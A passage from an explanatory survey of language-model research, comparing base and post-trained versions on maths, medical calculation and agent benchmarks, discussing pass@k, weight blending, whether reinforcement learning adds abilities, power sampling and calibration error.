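| Llama3-70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 | 69.9 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
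| Kimi K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

Without examples, the base version scores higher in seven of the eight pairs. With eight examples, each version scores higher in four pairs, and the chat versions score half a point higher on average. Munjal and colleagues suggest that reasoning is already active in base models, but that chat models need examples to activate it.

Every score in the study, including the headline gap of 32.67 points, is pass@20 rather than ordinary accuracy, so a model gets credit for a problem if any one of 20 answers is right. For base models, Munjal and colleagues generated these answers with chain-of-thought (CoT) decoding, in which the model starts from each of the 20 most probable first tokens and then chooses the most probable token at every step. For chat models, they drew 20 samples at a temperature of 0.05.

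Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At 0.05 the power is 20. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, it will choose the first with probability

0.6²⁰ / (0.6²⁰ + 0.4²⁰) ≈ 0.9997

The 20 chat answers were therefore probably close to copies of one another, while the 20 base answers all began differently.

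Pass@20 counts a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts is right, so it favours a model whose answers vary more. Suppose two models are both right in half of all their attempts. One has an even chance on every problem, so its pass@20 is 1 − 0.5²⁰, or almost 100%. The other always solves the same half of the problems and never the rest, so its pass@20 is 50%. Even a model that is right only one time in ten on each problem reaches 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

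Varying the first token changes a model's answers especially strongly. Wang and colleagues nearly doubled one base model's accuracy on MATH-500 by specifying how its answers began. Munjal and colleagues in effect had their base models try 20 openings per problem, then used the answer key to pick one that succeeded.

Munjal and colleagues tested whether base models perform comparably to chat models when the base models get a stronger sampling method, and found that they do on GSM8K. But with eight examples, the base models needed up to 20 varied attempts to match what the chat models achieved with little more than one, which suggests that the chat models were more accurate per attempt. Munjal and colleagues leave a comparison using identical sampling for both versions to future work.

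Low variety doesn't explain why the chat models did so badly without examples. Five of them scored between 58% and 70% without examples and between 91% and 98% with them. Kimi K2's chat version solved 94.2% of the competition problems in MATH-500 but only 67.6% of the school problems in GSM8K. School arithmetic is unlikely to be harder for a model than competition mathematics, so the answer format is the likelier cause. The prompt required chat models to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a structured data format. Base models could write freely, and a small helper model extracted their answers. Eight solved examples may have helped the chat models mainly by showing them what an answer should look like. Munjal and colleagues do not report a test that separates this from an effect on reasoning.

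The base version's lead also depended on the grading program. On MATH-500, the base version of Qwen3-14B was 10.8 points ahead of the chat version under one grader and 0.8 points ahead under another. For Qwen3-8B, switching graders eliminated a 12.4-point lead. A manual check showed that both graders rejected some correct answers because of how the model had typeset them.

### Altered problems and medical calculations

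If chat training mostly taught models to recognise familiar problems, chat models should lose their advantage over base models when the problems change. Munjal and colleagues tested this with MATH-Perturb Hard, which alters competition problems so that the usual method of solution no longer works. Kimi K2's chat version fell from 94.2% on MATH-500 to 76.3%, and Llama3-70B's from 59.8% to 22.2%. But they report these scores only for chat versions, so the drops don't establish that chat training made models more brittle. The altered problems may be harder for both versions. The size of the drop also depended on the grader, with Qwen3-14B losing 38 points under one and 16 under the other.

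On MedCalc, a set of about 1,000 clinical calculations, the base version did better without examples in six of the eight pairs, and its average lead across all eight was 10.4 points. With one solved example, its average lead fell to 6.7 points, but it did better in seven pairs. Examples therefore narrowed the gap much less than they did on GSM8K.

The breakdown by type of calculation suggests that lucky guesses explain part of this lead. Calculators for risk, severity and diagnosis typically add up points on a checklist, so the answer is a small whole number that a model can guess in 20 varied attempts, whereas laboratory values are harder to guess. Without examples, all eight base models scored higher than their chat versions on risk and diagnosis, but three of the chat versions scored higher on laboratory values, by 11 to 23 points. The smallest base model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 93.3% on diagnosis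 and 5.0% on dates, a gap that is hard to explain by medical knowledge.

The MedCalc table may also contain errors, since the base versions of SmolLM3-3B and Llama3-3B have identical scores in six of the seven categories despite coming from different developers. The result is therefore weak evidence that base models are better at medical calculation. A rerun with one attempt per question, or with the same sampling method for both versions, would be more informative.

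### Turning post-training down

A gap between two scores does not reveal what happens between the two sets of weights. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, explored this by blending base and chat models. For each weight they computed

W(λ) = W_base + λ · (W_chat − W_base)

where λ = 0 gives the base model, λ = 1 the chat model, and λ = 0.5 a model whose every weight lies halfway between the two. This requires no training. They tried nine values of λ on each of 18 open models.

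The test used 21 few-shot datasets covering knowledge, common sense, reading, logic and financial text. All prompts were plain documents without a chat template. Where a dataset had several prompts or scoring rules, each model's best result counted, which reduces the risk that one version scores lower because a format doesn't suit it. As with the GPT-4 exams, the main difference between the versions tested was their weights.

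The base version scored higher in nine of the 18 pairs and the chat version in the other nine. On average, the base versions scored 0.3 points higher, whereas GPT-4's base model scored 0.3 points lower than its chat version. The table shows eight of the models. Its last column gives the change in win rate, in percentage points, when the best blend replaces the chat model on AlpacaEval 2.0. In this test, a language model judges answers to open-ended requests against those of an early GPT-4 Turbo model.

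| Model | λ of best blend | Base | Chat | Best blend | Change on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 2/8 | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | −16.64 |
| Llama-3 70B | 3/8 | 68.5 | 66.6 | 70.4 | −6.02 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 4/8 | 69.0 | 69.8 | 71.3 | −5.30 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 5/8 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | −0.93 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 2/8 | 56.6 | 53.3 | 58.6 | −6.73 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 6/8 | 57.1 | 58.9 | 59.5 | −1.57 |
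| OLMo 7B | 5/8 | 51.1 | 49.1 | 52.7 | −6.79 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4/8 | 55.7 | 55.4 | 57.9 | −9.95 |

The chat version tends to do better than the base model in later releases. Llama 2 and Llama 3 lost accuracy in post-training, while Llama 3.1 and its successors gained. In the four 70B models, the share of post-training that works best in a blend of the two versions also rises with each release, from two eighths to five eighths. Developers seem to have become better at training chat models without reducing few-shot performance. İrsoy and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.3 may already have some of the benefit of blending, since its makers averaged checkpoints from the end of training.

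For 17 of the 18 models, some blend of the base and chat versions scored higher than either one. The gain over the better version was at most 2.5 points, and it is slightly overstated because λ was chosen on the same datasets that produced the final score. Only Mixtral 8x22B scored highest at λ = 0 (the base model), as every model would if post-training only harmed few-shot performance. Post-training therefore appears to make some changes that help, even when the prompt is a document full of examples, and some that hurt.

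For the larger models, a mild reduction barely lowered the AlpacaEval win rate. With the relative loss in win rate capped at 1%, a blend at λ = 0.625 raised Llama-2 70B's few-shot score by 5.9%. The corresponding gain for Llama-3.3 70B was 1.7%.

### Estimating how common things are

A base model learns to match the frequencies in its training text, so one might expect it to be better than a chat model at judging how common something is. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested this kind of knowledge with questions drawn from US surveys. A typical question asks whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, with "yes" and "no" as lettered options. The normalized probabilities of the letters count as the model's estimate, averaged over different orders of the options. The score is

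100 · max(1 − D(model) / min(D(uniform), D(constant)), 0)

Here D is the sum of the absolute differences between an estimate and the survey's figures, averaged over groups of people. The uniform estimate gives every answer the same probability, and the constant estimate gives the more common answer a probability of 1. Suppose that 20% of a group say yes and the model estimates 35%. The model is off by 0.15 for each answer, so its D is 0.30. D is 0.60 for the uniform estimate and 0.40 for the constant one, so the model scores 100 · (1 − 0.30/0.40) = 25. It would score zero if it estimated 40% or more.

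Plečko and colleagues compared five pairs of base and chat models on 94 tasks, in which each question specified two to five characteristics, such as age, sex and income. The chat version did at least as well as the base version in all five families. On some tasks, chat training raised the score from zero to above zero. Less often, it lowered the score, including on some tasks for the DeepSeek and Gemma 3 models.

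Scores were low overall, however. With yes-or-no questions, the best chat model averaged 17 out of 100 on these tasks. Answering with the national average for every group would have scored 46 on a subset of them. Plečko and colleagues describe the effect of instruction tuning as insubstantial.

The test also suited chat models because it gave neither version solved examples. In Plečko and colleagues' illustrative example of the method, the two answer letters have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.03, which leaves 96% for other tokens. A few-shot version of the benchmark would show whether the base models lack the knowledge or just fail to answer in letters. Even a perfect model of text might do badly, though, because people don't write about drug use or diabetes in proportion to how common they are.

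### Does post-training mainly teach style?

The near-ties on few-shot tests fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, that post-training mostly teaches format and style. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023 with LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model fine-tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Human judges found its answers competitive with those of chat models that had gone through far more post-training. Later that year, Lin and colleagues went further with URIAL, which changes no weights. It places a few fixed examples of good assistant answers before the user's question, and the base model continues in the same manner.

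Both projects relied largely on judgements of open-ended answers, where a clear and well-organised reply makes a good impression. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, looked at tests with objective answers instead. They fine-tuned models with fewer than 10 billion weights on growing numbers of examples, then measured their performance in mathematics, coding and reasoning. For mathematics and reasoning, a handful of examples was enough to give a model the right style, but its accuracy kept rising as they added more. The gains followed a power law,

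P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is performance, D is the number of fine-tuning examples and b is a constant fitted to the data. If b were 10, for instance, then a hundred times as many examples would multiply performance by 100^0.1 ≈ 1.58, enough to raise a score of 30% to about 48%. Such a law can only hold over a limited range, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

These results count against the claim that a small amount of data is enough to finish training a model, but they are weaker evidence about where skills come from. Raghavendra and colleagues take them to mean that models can learn and apply new information in post-training. But accuracy could also keep rising because each additional example makes the model somewhat more reliable at using methods it already learned in pretraining. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to compare the fine-tuned model with the base model's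 best performance under prompting, and check whether the fine-tuned model solves problems that the base model never does. Reinforcement learning on reasoning raises the same problem on a larger scale.

How well the hypothesis fits the newer evidence also depends on what exactly it claims. It holds up fairly well on knowledge. In Laubrock's tests, post-training sometimes helped a model use what its base version already represented. The improvement on TruthfulQA is probably similar, because the pretraining data must have included both the proverb and the facts for a model to choose between them. But if "style" includes whether a model gives the true answer rather than a popular saying, or whether it works through a problem before answering, then style accounts for a good part of what a benchmark measures, and calling it superficial is misleading.

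İrsoy and colleagues' blends also count against the strict version. Their few-shot prompts already showed each model the answer format, yet blends with some post-training nearly always did better than the base model. The differences are small, and a general benefit of averaging weights could explain some of them, but they suggest that post-training adds something the examples in the prompt cannot.

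### Which tasks favour which version

Chat versions have their clearest advantage on open-ended requests. İrsoy and colleagues measured AlpacaEval win rates for 17 models, and in every case the blend that did best on few-shot tasks scored 0.9 to 16.6 points lower than the full chat model. Chat versions also do better on questions that invite a common false answer, if GPT-4's result on TruthfulQA is typical.

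Small models benefit from chat training in competition mathematics. On MATH-500, Llama3-3B scored 29.0% in its base version and 67.2% in its chat version, and SmolLM3-3B rose from 72.0% to 86.2%. These are Munjal and colleagues' pass@20 scores, which favour the base models, so the chat versions' advantage per attempt was probably larger. Both gaps stayed above 11 points under the second grader. In the three largest models, which have 70 billion weights or more, the chat version led by at most 7.2 points.

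When the prompt includes several solved examples, base and chat versions do about equally well on factual and exam questions, and which one leads varies by model. Among models from 2023 and early 2024, base versions had an advantage on these few-shot tests. İrsoy and colleagues attribute this partly to chat models' tendency to give long, conversational replies when the task calls for a label or a few words copied from a passage. They cite 2024 work by Cuconasu and others in which base models were also better at answering questions from retrieved documents. The few-shot advantage has mostly disappeared in later Llama and Mistral releases.

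Base models also do well when an evaluator draws many varied answers and can reliably recognise a correct one.

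## Does further training add abilities that prompting cannot find in the base model?

A base model given many varied attempts at a hard problem may solve it once, while a version trained further with reinforcement learning solves it almost every time. Researchers disagree about whether the training taught the model to solve the problem or made it reliable at something the base model could already do. The second view extends the superficial alignment hypothesis from style to reasoning. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers.

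*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes *capability expansion* from *efficiency improvement*. Capability expansion means that the trained model can solve at least one problem that its starting model cannot solve in any number of attempts. Efficiency improvement means that both can solve a problem, but the trained model succeeds more often. Researchers cannot test the first definition literally, because a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability and would eventually write a correct solution to any problem if given unlimited attempts. They therefore set a limit, usually between 8 and 1,024 attempts, and count a problem as beyond the model's ability if every attempt fails.

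### Where the base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared pass@k before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B, three Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and a mathematical variant of the 7-billion model. The six mathematics tests ranged from the school problems of GSM8K to AIME 2024, a US competition for strong school pupils. Developers had applied RLVR to the base models without supervised fine-tuning first. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but after tens or hundreds of attempts, depending on the model and the test, the base models caught up and usually went ahead. On the Minerva test, the 32B base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts.

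An extreme example shows how a weaker model can score higher when given many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while its trained version always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt, they score 5% and 60%. With 64 attempts, the base model reaches 1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 96% and the trained model stays at 60%. The base model overtakes it at the 18th attempt because it still has a small chance of solving the problems that the trained model never solves.

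The team saw a milder version of this when they trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves. They used 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH set for training, then tested the model on 821 others and on MATH-500. The table shows the scores in per cent.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, k = 1 | Omni-MATH, k = 256 | MATH-500, k = 1 | MATH-500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
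| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On Omni-MATH, the first 150 training steps produced most of the gain at k = 1 and lowered the score at k = 256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised the k = 1 score by 3.2 points and lowered the k = 256 score by 4.4. On MATH-500, models trained with each of the six reinforcement-learning algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared scored 0.2 to 1.2 points above the base model at k = 256. This doesn't fit their claim that base models consistently surpass trained ones on every benchmark. Their data support the more modest conclusion that the trained models' large advantage at k = 1 shrinks to roughly nothing at k = 256 and can turn into a loss if training on the same problems goes on for long.

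The way RLVR works makes this plausible. In GRPO, the algorithm behind most of these models, the model writes a group of answers to one problem, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training signal for an answer is

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one answer in a group of eight is right, it gets a signal of about +2.65 and each wrong answer gets about −0.38, so the right answer becomes more probable. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. When the base model solves a problem only once in a thousand attempts, about 0.8% of groups of eight contain a right answer. GRPO therefore strengthens solutions that the model already samples fairly often, while rarer solutions provide little training signal.

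Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each version solved. On AIME 2024, the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in at least one sample. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. For two of the problems, the team measured the perplexity of the trained model's answers under the base model. The perplexity was low, so they concluded that the base model was likely to produce such answers itself.

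That last inference is weak, even apart from the small sample. Perplexity averages over all tokens, so it can be low even when a few steps are improbable. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on six tokens to which the base model gives a probability of 0.01 each. Compared with a case in which those six tokens are certain, the perplexity is less than 3% higher, but that exact solution is 10¹² times less likely to appear.

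Yue and colleagues gave both versions the same prompt without solved examples, so that examples would not influence the reasoning. For many of the models, this prompt used a chat template, and the base models often replied with unformatted or nonsensical text. The gap at k = 1 therefore includes any errors that a good few-shot prompt would have fixed. The base models' result at large k is more impressive because they reached it with a prompt that did not suit them.

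The claim applies only to RLVR, not to all post-training. Yue and colleagues also tested *distillation*, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored well above the base model at every k they tried. Commercial reasoning models usually combine both kinds of training. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Tsinghua paper: Does RL Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity* pointed out that DeepSeek-R1 mixes supervised and reinforcement learning, so a test of the claim would have to use R1-Zero, a weaker version trained only with reinforcement learning.

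### Lucky guesses and faulty reasoning

Pass@k on mathematics problems usually checks only the final answer, which a model can get right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing blindly would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴) of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Base models vary their answers more than models with further training do, so luck probably helps them more.

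Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model sometimes got right without any reasoning, which left 18. Among the hard ones left, the base model had a sound solution for five of six, not counting one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. So the base model's successes are not all luck, but a dozen AIME cases are too few to show how much of its lead at k = 1,024 would remain without lucky guesses.

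Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, automated the check. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K samples has both a correct answer and correct reasoning. They used an 8-billion-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek to judge the reasoning and confirmed its reliability by hand on some cases. They then compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR. The base model caught up at a moderately large K on the ordinary measure, which requires only a correct answer, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024.

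If the judge's verdicts are correct, the trained model solves some problems with sound reasoning that the base model does not in a thousand attempts. Yue and colleagues did not find this kind of evidence. But Wen and colleagues count reasoning as correct only if it is complete as well as accurate. A judge that requires every step to be written out could reject terse but sound solutions from a base model, which has not been trained to write out its steps.

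They also offer a proof that rewarding answers alone improves reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, β the same chance for faulty reasoning, p the share of samples with sound reasoning and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In large groups, the average GRPO signal is

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ  faulty reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

With α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and p = 0.2, these come to about +1.46 and −0.36, so sound reasoning becomes more common even though the program does not check it. The proof assumes that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does, which is a mild assumption. It also requires samples of both kinds, so if p is zero, there is no sound reasoning to reinforce. The proof therefore explains how RLVR makes sound reasoning more common, which Yue and colleagues would accept, but leaves open whether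 RLVR can produce reasoning that the base model lacks.

### Training for longer

ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu and others, also challenged the claim. According to Wen and colleagues, it argued that earlier experiments may have trained on a single subject and stopped before the model had time to explore. The project trained for longer on a wider range of tasks, and reported new reasoning patterns and success on problems that the starting model had not solved. Four of its members later worked on *The Invisible Leash?* by Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), which found that, across the models and benchmarks it studied, more questions had a verified success only before RLVR than only after it.

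Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested 20 released models, including ProRL's second version, and split each gain in accuracy into three parts. *Finishing* is the gain from completing an answer within the token limit, *reliability* the gain from being right more often once finished, and *reach* the gain from solving problems that the starting model could not. Without reach, the split is

F = (change in finishing rate) × (trained model's accuracy when finished)
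P = (starting model's finishing rate) × (change in accuracy when finished)

where F stands for finishing and P for reliability. If a model used to finish 50% of its answers and got 80% of those right, and training raises the figures to 80% and 85%, its score rises from 40% to 68%. Finishing accounts for 0.30 × 0.85 = 25.5 points of the gain and reliability for 0.50 × 0.05 = 2.5.

Yang counts a problem towards reach if the starting model finished all eight of its attempts and got every one wrong. Because either model can miss a problem by bad luck, he then subtracts the starting model's score on problems that the trained model failed all eight times. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. On physics, at the token limit used in its training, ProRL's second version gained only by finishing more of its attempts. The trained models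 solved 144 physics problems that their starting models did not, but only about five of these (3.5%) still counted after Yang drew more samples or read the solutions.

Giving the starting models more tokens often improved their scores as much as training had. On one selection of problems where the trained models did better under a limit of 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and the starting models scored 44%. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%. Scoring higher within 4,000 tokens is a real improvement for anyone who pays by the token, but it isn't evidence that training added knowledge.

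These results weaken ProRL's claim but don't quite settle the question about base models. All 20 models were trained from "thinking" models, which had already learned long reasoning, in many cases by distillation, and so may have had less left to gain than a pretrained base model does. Yang's main physics set also contained only problems that another thinking model could sometimes solve, which limits how large reach can be. He did check the result on 671 problems without this filter.

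A controlled experiment shows that reinforcement learning can cross the boundary in at least some settings. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) used artificial problems that a model solves by applying rules of a grammar, with a limit of 256 tokens per solution. The ordinary solution to the harder problems exceeds this limit. The pretrained model almost never solved them, even in 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it solved them reliably within 16, so it must have found shorter solutions. With a higher limit the pretrained model might have solved them too, so part of this gain could count as finishing in Yang's terms. But finishing within the limit required a different method, because cutting out hesitation would not have shortened the ordinary solution enough.

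*KARL* (2026) claims a similar expansion for agents that search for information over many steps. After three rounds of training, the model's best result in two attempts beat the best of 16 from GLM 4.5 Air, the model it started from. This is a large gain in efficiency, but 16 attempts are too few to establish that training added new abilities. In the mathematics experiments, trained models were often still well ahead of their base models at 16 attempts but lost that lead when both were given more.

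### Sampling answers by their overall probability

If RLVR mostly raises the probability of answers that a model was already likely to give, a better way of sampling might achieve the same effect without training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried this by drawing answers from the *power distribution*, which is formed by raising the probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescaling the results to add up to 1. They used α = 4, so an answer that was twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely.

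Lowering the temperature has a similar effect, but it works on one token at a time rather than on whole answers. Suppose that an answer can begin in two ways. The first opening has a single continuation, which gives a complete answer with probability 0.40. The second has three, each giving a complete answer with probability 0.20. With α = 2, the power distribution gives the openings weights of 0.40² = 0.16 and 3 × 0.20² = 0.12, so the first is chosen 57% of the time. Low-temperature sampling gives them weights of 0.40² = 0.16 and 0.60² = 0.36, so the first is chosen only 31% of the time, even though it leads to the most probable answer. Karan and Du suggest that this matters in reasoning, where an attractive first step can lead to many mediocre continuations.

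Nobody can list every possible answer, so they approximate the distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts the new version with probability

min{1, [p(new)^α · q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α · q(new | old)]}

Here p is the base model's probability for a version, and q is the chance of proposing one version from the other. Including q corrects for versions that come up often only because they are easy to propose. After ten rewrites, the model moves on to the next block. The procedure uses only the base model's own probabilities, without an answer key or reward. For a typical MATH-500 answer, it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

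The table shows percentage accuracy with one final answer. HumanEval is the programming test that Chen and colleagues made for Codex, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
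| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovers about 86% of the gain from GRPO for both models, and low temperature alone recovers more than half. On HumanEval, power sampling does better than GRPO, which had trained the models only on mathematics. The largest lead over GRPO that Karan and Du report, 59.8 points on HumanEval, comes from a third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which is a chat model rather than a base model. GRPO had lowered its score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

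How much reinforcement learning appears to add also depends on how an evaluator questions the base model. Yue and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B at 34.5% on MATH-500, while the same model scored 49.8% here under ordinary sampling and 62.8% at a low temperature. The trained versions scored about 74% in both studies, so the apparent gain ranges from about 11 to about 40 points.

Power sampling did much worse in a later test by Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. For Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, it raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. The baseline already had some of the benefit because it used a lower temperature than ordinary sampling. On AIME 2024, power sampling scored 9.6%, slightly below the 10.0% of standard sampling. With power sampling, more of the AIME answers ended in repetition, perhaps because models assign high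 probability to repeated text, and almost twice as many had no final answer.

The failure may be due more to the algorithm than to the idea. Metropolis–Hastings finds the probable answers only after enough rewrites, and AIME solutions are long. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe the standard sampler as slow and compute-heavy because it picks positions at random, when only a few matter. *Power-SMC* (2026) targets the same distribution 7 to 40 times faster, but its tests do not include the AIME. Until a better sampler succeeds on problems as hard as the AIME's, the claim that sampling can replace reinforcement learning holds only for easier ones.

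### One token in 25

Zhang and colleagues also measured which of a trained model's choices account for its gain. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and tested the base and trained versions on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They then built a hybrid called RL-Replace, which compares the two models' most probable tokens at each step. If the tokens match, the hybrid samples the next token from the base model as usual. If they differ, as they did at about 4% of positions, it uses the trained model's choice.

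| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2022–2025 | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 128 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| Trained with GRPO | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| Hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 61.0 | 67.5 |

The first two rows repeat, on newer models, the pattern that Yue and colleagues found. The base model caught up with the trained model between 128 and 256 attempts. The same happened with Qwen3-8B, whose base model led by 68.3% to 66.8% at k = 256. The hybrid nearly matched the trained model with one attempt, and with 256 it solved more problems. Its lead over the base model at k = 256 could be due to chance, since the 95% interval (−0.3 to 10.7 points) includes zero. The trained model's decisions therefore help without the loss of variety that comes with the rest of its training, but there's no firm evidence that they let the hybrid solve problems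 that the base model can't.

A prompt can supply some of these decisions. Every hybrid answer began with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word, with no other help, raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain from training. Wang and colleagues had found much larger effects from such openings on the easier MATH-500. The remaining decisions depend on what the model has just written. The trained model often wrote "Wait" and checked its work, but when Zhang and colleagues made the base model write "Wait" where the trained model tended to, accuracy dropped to 4.5%. Using the base model's own most likely token at the points of disagreement, after the same opening, gave 14.7%.

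It is hard to see how a fixed instruction could specify when a model should recheck a particular step thousands of tokens later. Solved examples might work better because they could show such checks within a solution. Yue and colleagues deliberately left examples out, and Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same prompt asking for a boxed answer, so neither comparison measures how much of the gain a carefully chosen few-shot prompt would recover on hard problems.

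### Agents

The difference between a base model and its chat version can be far larger when they work as agents than when they take exams. An *agent* is a language model inside a program that lets it act repeatedly, for example by running commands on a computer and reading the results. In March 2024, METR (formerly ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published a comparison of several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks. These included fixing a faulty server, building a small website, solving short programming puzzles and answering science questions with web searches allowed.

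METR gave the base model a few-shot demonstration of how an agent behaves and ran it in a simple program that accepts actions as text. The base model completed 5±2% of the tasks. The June 2023 chat version, in the same program, completed 30±6%. METR then gave the agent better tools and prompts and added a second model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. These changes raised the result to 38±6%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

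On OpenAI's multiple-choice exams, GPT-4's base and chat versions scored almost the same on average. Agent tasks may differ partly because errors accumulate over many steps. If a task takes 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets 90% of steps right completes the task 12% of the time, and one that gets 98% right completes it 67% of the time. An exam question with a worked example is much less demanding. An agent also has to write each action in a form that the program accepts, notice when a command has failed and stop when the task is done. Chat training can reinforce all of these skills.

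It is unknown how much of the gap a better prompt would close. METR spent only a day or two on few-shot prompts for the base model and says that better results are likely possible. Small differences between agent programs clearly matter, since two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same chat model. METR also chose some groups of tasks because a GPT-4 agent could solve part of them, which may exaggerate differences between agents of about that strength. The 5% figure is best read as the GPT-4 base model's result with little elicitation.

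### Present in some sample, or usable without an answer key

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, even if there is no way to tell which one. In Zhang and colleagues' results on the 120 AIME problems, the base model produced a correct answer to 30.0% of them within 16 attempts. Without an answer key, a common way to choose is to take the most frequent of the 16 answers, but this was right only 16.7% of the time, averaged over the four years. The trained model did better than the base model's vote with a single attempt, at 19.3%, and reached 25.8% with a vote over 16.

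Besides voting, a user can choose answers by power sampling, which relies on the model's own probabilities and worked well on MATH-500 but badly on the AIME. Where a program can easily check answers, as with code that comes with tests, a user can run the base model many times and keep whatever passes. The user can then obtain the high score at large k by making that many attempts. When the user has no way to check answers, reinforcement learning adds an ability that matters in practice, even if every solution was already among the base model's samples.

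The difference between succeeding in one of many attempts and succeeding on the first matters more for agents, because they often cannot try again. METR's tasks did not let an agent make several submissions and get feedback on each. GPT-4's base model might have done better with many runs, but a user who picked one of the tasks at random and ran the agent once would have had a 95% chance of seeing it fail.

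## Why are a base model's probabilities often better calibrated?

Without an answer key, the easiest way to judge whether to trust a model's answer is to look at the probability the model assigns to it. For base models, this probability is often accurate. About 70% of the answers that a base model gives a 70% probability tend to be right. A chat model that is right just as often may assign the same answers 90% or more. This is probably because pretraining penalises every inaccurate probability, while much of post-training rewards the answer regardless of the probability the model assigned to it.

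### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). An evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and computes

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

where n_m is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. One bin holds 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.90, and 48 of them (80%) are right. The other holds 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.60, and 26 of them (65%) are right. The error is

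0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08

or 8 percentage points. The model is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, and taking absolute values keeps these errors from cancelling out. A comparison of overall averages (78% confidence, 74% accuracy) would have shown a gap of only 4 points.

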